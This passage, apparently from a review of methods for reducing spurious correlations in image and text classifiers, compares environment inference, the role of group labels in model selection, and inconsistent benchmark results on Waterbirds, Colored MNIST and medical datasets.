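Reweighting the sexes cannot help, because within each sex the pacemaker still predicts the diagnosis as well as it did before. Reducing the gap between the sexes requires groups that break the link between pacemaker and diagnosis. Grouping by the second attribute did worse than ERM in ten of the 16 combinations of dataset and method, which include two further methods.

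Reweighting the two groups produces exactly the same distribution as reweighting the four combinations of attribute and label, even though the two groups do not distinguish those combinations. The rarest of the eight combinations rises from 1.25% of the data to 5%, and the most common falls from 23.75% to 13.6%. A frontend that finds only these two groups therefore loses nothing in this setting.

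The accuracy in the last column was still 74.1% when half of the attribute-and-label annotations were randomised. This is encouraging for inferred groups, but these annotation errors were random, while a frontend tends to make systematic mistakes, such as missing the minority examples that look most like the majority.

The remaining divergence predicted performance on the balanced test data well, with absolute correlations between 0.73 and 0.97. But calculating it requires knowing the spurious attribute and the test distribution, so it is more useful for explaining results than for choosing groups in practice.

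### Can features predict the environments?

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift*, propose a check that does not require the true groups. Their method generates synthetic training data and uses a risk-variance penalty to learn stable features. They argue that the penalty can work only if the features help predict the environment. For each dataset, they measure the mutual information between the environment and the single most informative feature, and require it to be at least 0.05 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm).

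Cao and colleagues' four industrial datasets scored between 0.396 and 0.626 nats. They built the environments by clustering for two of the datasets, which cover truck failures and metro-train sensors. The other two use recorded operating conditions and measurement batches. The highest score came from clustering the features directly, which almost guarantees that the clusters can be predicted from those features.

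Predictable environments are not always useful. If brightness is one of the features, dividing photographs at the median brightness scores 0.69 nats, more than any of the four datasets, even if the background predicts the label equally well in both halves. When the features are colour and shape, the check would reject the best division available for Colored MNIST, which is by whether an image's colour agrees with its label. This division scores zero because neither feature alone helps to predict the environment.

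Cao and colleagues also compare how much the environment reveals about the label with how much it reveals about a model's prediction of the label. They treat a difference near zero as consistent with the features explaining any link between environment and label. This is weak evidence, because in the same Colored MNIST division both quantities are zero for a model that follows colour, even though colour and environment together determine the label exactly.

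Varying the strength of the invariance penalty is a more direct test of whether the environments help. On simulated jet-engine data, the typical error in predicting remaining life fell from 111.5 without the penalty to 107.6 at the best strength, each from a single run. Five runs at that strength averaged 108.7, with a standard deviation of about 1. These environments came from recorded operating conditions, so the result doesn't show whether clustered environments help. On the metro data, where clustering produced the environments, the error fell from 0.583 without the penalty to between 0.476 and 0.578, depending on the strength. The standard deviation between runs was 0.029, so the penalty probably helped, but the best strength is uncertain.

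### Group labels in model selection

Many methods train without group labels but still use them to choose settings. A researcher trains several versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on group-labelled validation data. These validation labels can have a large effect. Without them, EIIL lost its advantage over ERM on Waterbirds.

Alloula and colleagues measured the effect for Just Train Twice by changing only the groups used to select the final model. The table gives the AUC (the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) on balanced test data.

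| Dataset | ERM | No validation groups | Groups by spurious attribute and label | Range over all groupings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.792 | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.890–0.936 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.740 | 0.734 | 0.791 | 0.682–0.791 |
| Blond hair | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.943 | 0.943–0.948 |
| Toxic comments | 0.805 | 0.786 | 0.831 | 0.776–0.831 |

Just Train Twice beat ERM on chest X-rays and toxic comments when these groups were available for model selection, but did worse than ERM when no groups were available. More detailed groups did not always give better results. Model selection with all eight combinations gave the lowest X-ray score, 0.682, although these groups were the best for *training*. The low score probably arose because some combinations had very few validation images. The rarest combination would account for only about 40 of the 3,225 X-rays in the biased data, before splitting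 them into training and validation sets.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe SupER, their method in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, as free of group labels, but they stop training when worst-group validation accuracy peaks. They say that SupER does not need this rule and that they use it only for a fair comparison with earlier work. The rule still affects the scores. In some of their tests, the validation data come from the test distribution. For example, one task trains on cats and dogs in various settings, none of them near shelves, but the test images and the 81 validation images all show cats and dogs near shelves.

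Supervision can also come from a second model. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), one of the methods tested by Delzer and Bender, alters each image until the classifier's prediction changes. A "teacher" then judges whether the class has actually changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. CFKD uses no group labels and had the highest average group accuracy on six of nine dataset versions. But the teacher was a model trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, so CFKD received information that the other methods did not. Bender also helped to develop CFKD, so the test is not fully independent.

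The selection rules in these studies rely on different kinds of outside knowledge.

| Method | Rule for choosing settings or when to stop | Outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| EIIL on CivilComments | Highest worst-group validation accuracy | Group labels |
| SupER | Highest worst-group validation accuracy | Group labels, including for groups absent from training |
| CFKD | Largest share of altered images whose class has really changed | A teacher trained on balanced data |
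| XRM, when inferring environments | Most labels flipped at the end of training | None |
| Neural classification tree | Highest accuracy in the worst *inferred* group | None |
| Just Train Twice without groups | Highest overall validation accuracy | None |

The rules that use no outside knowledge also have weaknesses. Overall accuracy can favour a model that uses the shortcut, because the shortcut usually works in the validation data too. XRM's rule assumes that the bias its networks amplify is the harmful one. The tree's rule depends on the quality of its inferred groups.

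### When the validation set has two minority examples

Even correct group labels are of little use if there are too few of them. To imitate medical applications with scarce data, Delzer and Bender used 800 training images and 200 validation images for most of their datasets, with a spurious feature that was 98% reliable in at least one class. This left eight training images and two validation images in each minority group.

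With two images, a group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose one model's true accuracy on a minority group is 80% and another's is 60%. If their errors are independent, the better model scores higher on the two images only 46% of the time. They tie 39% of the time, and the worse model scores higher the other 15%. With 133 images, the number of waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds validation set, the better model would score higher more than 99.9% of the time.

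Delzer and Bender ran the methods that need group labels twice, first with the true labels and then with inferred ones. They inferred the labels using spectral relevance analysis, which clusters heatmaps showing which parts of an image influenced the classifier. The table gives average group accuracy for two of the methods. The classifiers were ResNet-18 networks, which are small by current standards, and were trained from scratch.

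| Dataset | Uncorrected | Group DRO, true labels | Group DRO, inferred | Reweighting, true labels | Reweighting, inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured squares, two minority groups | 51.1% | 61.3% | 64.2% | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| Coloured squares, one minority group | 68.1% | 77.1% | 76.8% | 73.9% | 68.8% |
| Smiling faces, two minority groups | 51.3% | 56.3% | 59.6% | 57.5% | 54.0% |
| Tissue from two hospitals, one minority group | 75.4% | 81.0% | 77.0% | 81.8% | 77.5% |
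| Ovarian follicles | 72.5% | 79.2% | 73.5% | 82.7% | 76.1% |

"Reweighting" means deep feature reweighting. On the two medical datasets, the inferred labels gave only 15% to 35% of the improvement that the true labels gave. Group DRO sometimes did better with inferred labels than with true ones. Delzer and Bender think this result is most likely due to unreliable model selection, since each minority group has two validation images.

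Delzer and Bender could not obtain usable inferred labels for the other four of the nine dataset versions. These included both versions of the blond-hair task, where the spurious feature is gender. Gender shows up in many parts of a face, so the heatmaps did not form clear clusters. Even the successful clusterings sometimes took extensive tuning, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who did not already know the spurious feature could reproduce them.

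The study did not include EIIL, XRM or heterogeneous risk minimisation, so it does not show how well their inferred groups would work. But these methods would face the same shortage of minority examples in training, and any that select settings by group would face it in validation too.

### Waterbirds without minority examples

Liu and colleagues also tested SupER on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matches the type of bird in every training image. The table gives worst-group accuracy on this version and the standard one. The last row shows results for an ERM model trained and tested on images with the background removed.

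| Method | Standard version | No minority images in training |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.9% | 46.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.4% | 61.3% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 86.5% | 62.1% |
| IRM | 76.2% | 57.0% |
| Group DRO | 87.2% | 56.5% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 89.7% | 48.2% |
| SupER | 84.4% | 79.7% |
| ERM without backgrounds | 85.6% | 83.0% |

Liu and colleagues did not report EIIL or heterogeneous risk minimisation in this comparison, but no frontend could expose the background here by splitting the training data. The background predicts the label perfectly across the whole training set, and therefore in every subset of it. Group DRO has only two groups left, which are the two classes.

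SupER gets around this with outside information from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. It uses CLIP to find which parts of the picture match the phrase "a bird", and trains its own features to separate those parts from the rest. The final classifier uses only the bird-related features. Liu and colleagues give a thought experiment to show why outside information is needed. If the same images had the labels "water background" and "land background", the numerical training data would be identical, but the background would now be the right feature to use. The training data therefore can't determine which feature is right without a description of the task.

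SupER's advantage is large, but its validation set contained 133 waterbirds on land and 466 landbirds on water. A user with no minority examples could not apply the same stopping rule. Model selection on these images may also partly explain why several other methods beat ERM by 10 to 16 points without any minority images in training.

On standard Waterbirds, four methods in the table beat the model given images without backgrounds. Liu and colleagues suggest that these methods may be overfitting to the benchmark, which is possible after years of tuning on the same images. But the model without backgrounds is not a true upper limit, because only 23% of the training images show waterbirds and ordinary ERM does not correct that imbalance. A method that gives rare groups more weight could do better on waterbirds for that reason alone.

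### The same method in different papers

Published scores for the same method can differ by more than the reported gap between two methods. The table compares worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for EIIL and ERM in four of the papers discussed earlier.

| Paper | ERM | EIIL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creager and colleagues, 2021 | 60.3% | 78.7% | +18.4 |
| Huang and colleagues, 2022 | 72.8% | 68.6% | −4.2 |
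| Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024, without validation group labels | 66.4% | 64.5% | −1.9 |
| Garg and colleagues, 2026, with validation group labels | 63.3% | 87.3% | +24.0 |

EIIL does much better than ERM in some papers and slightly worse in others. This is partly because Huang and colleagues trained on most of the validation set, Pezeshki and colleagues combined new ERM runs with older EIIL results, and EIIL's performance depends heavily on when its reference model stops training.

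Published scores for the same method also differ on Colored MNIST, even though the task is artificial and easy to reproduce. EIIL reached 68.4% in its original paper and 67.2% in tests by Lin and colleagues, but only 54.2% in another published comparison. The papers differ in label noise, sample size and tuning. Label noise limits a classifier that uses only shape to 75% when a quarter of the labels are flipped and 80% when a fifth are, so the same score can represent different degrees of success.

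The original version of heterogeneous risk minimisation had the lowest error in most of its own tests, but scored about 50% on a synthetic classification task in a later paper. Its gates cannot separate features that are mixed together. Users therefore need to check whether both the test data and their own data have the structure the method assumes before relying on a published score.
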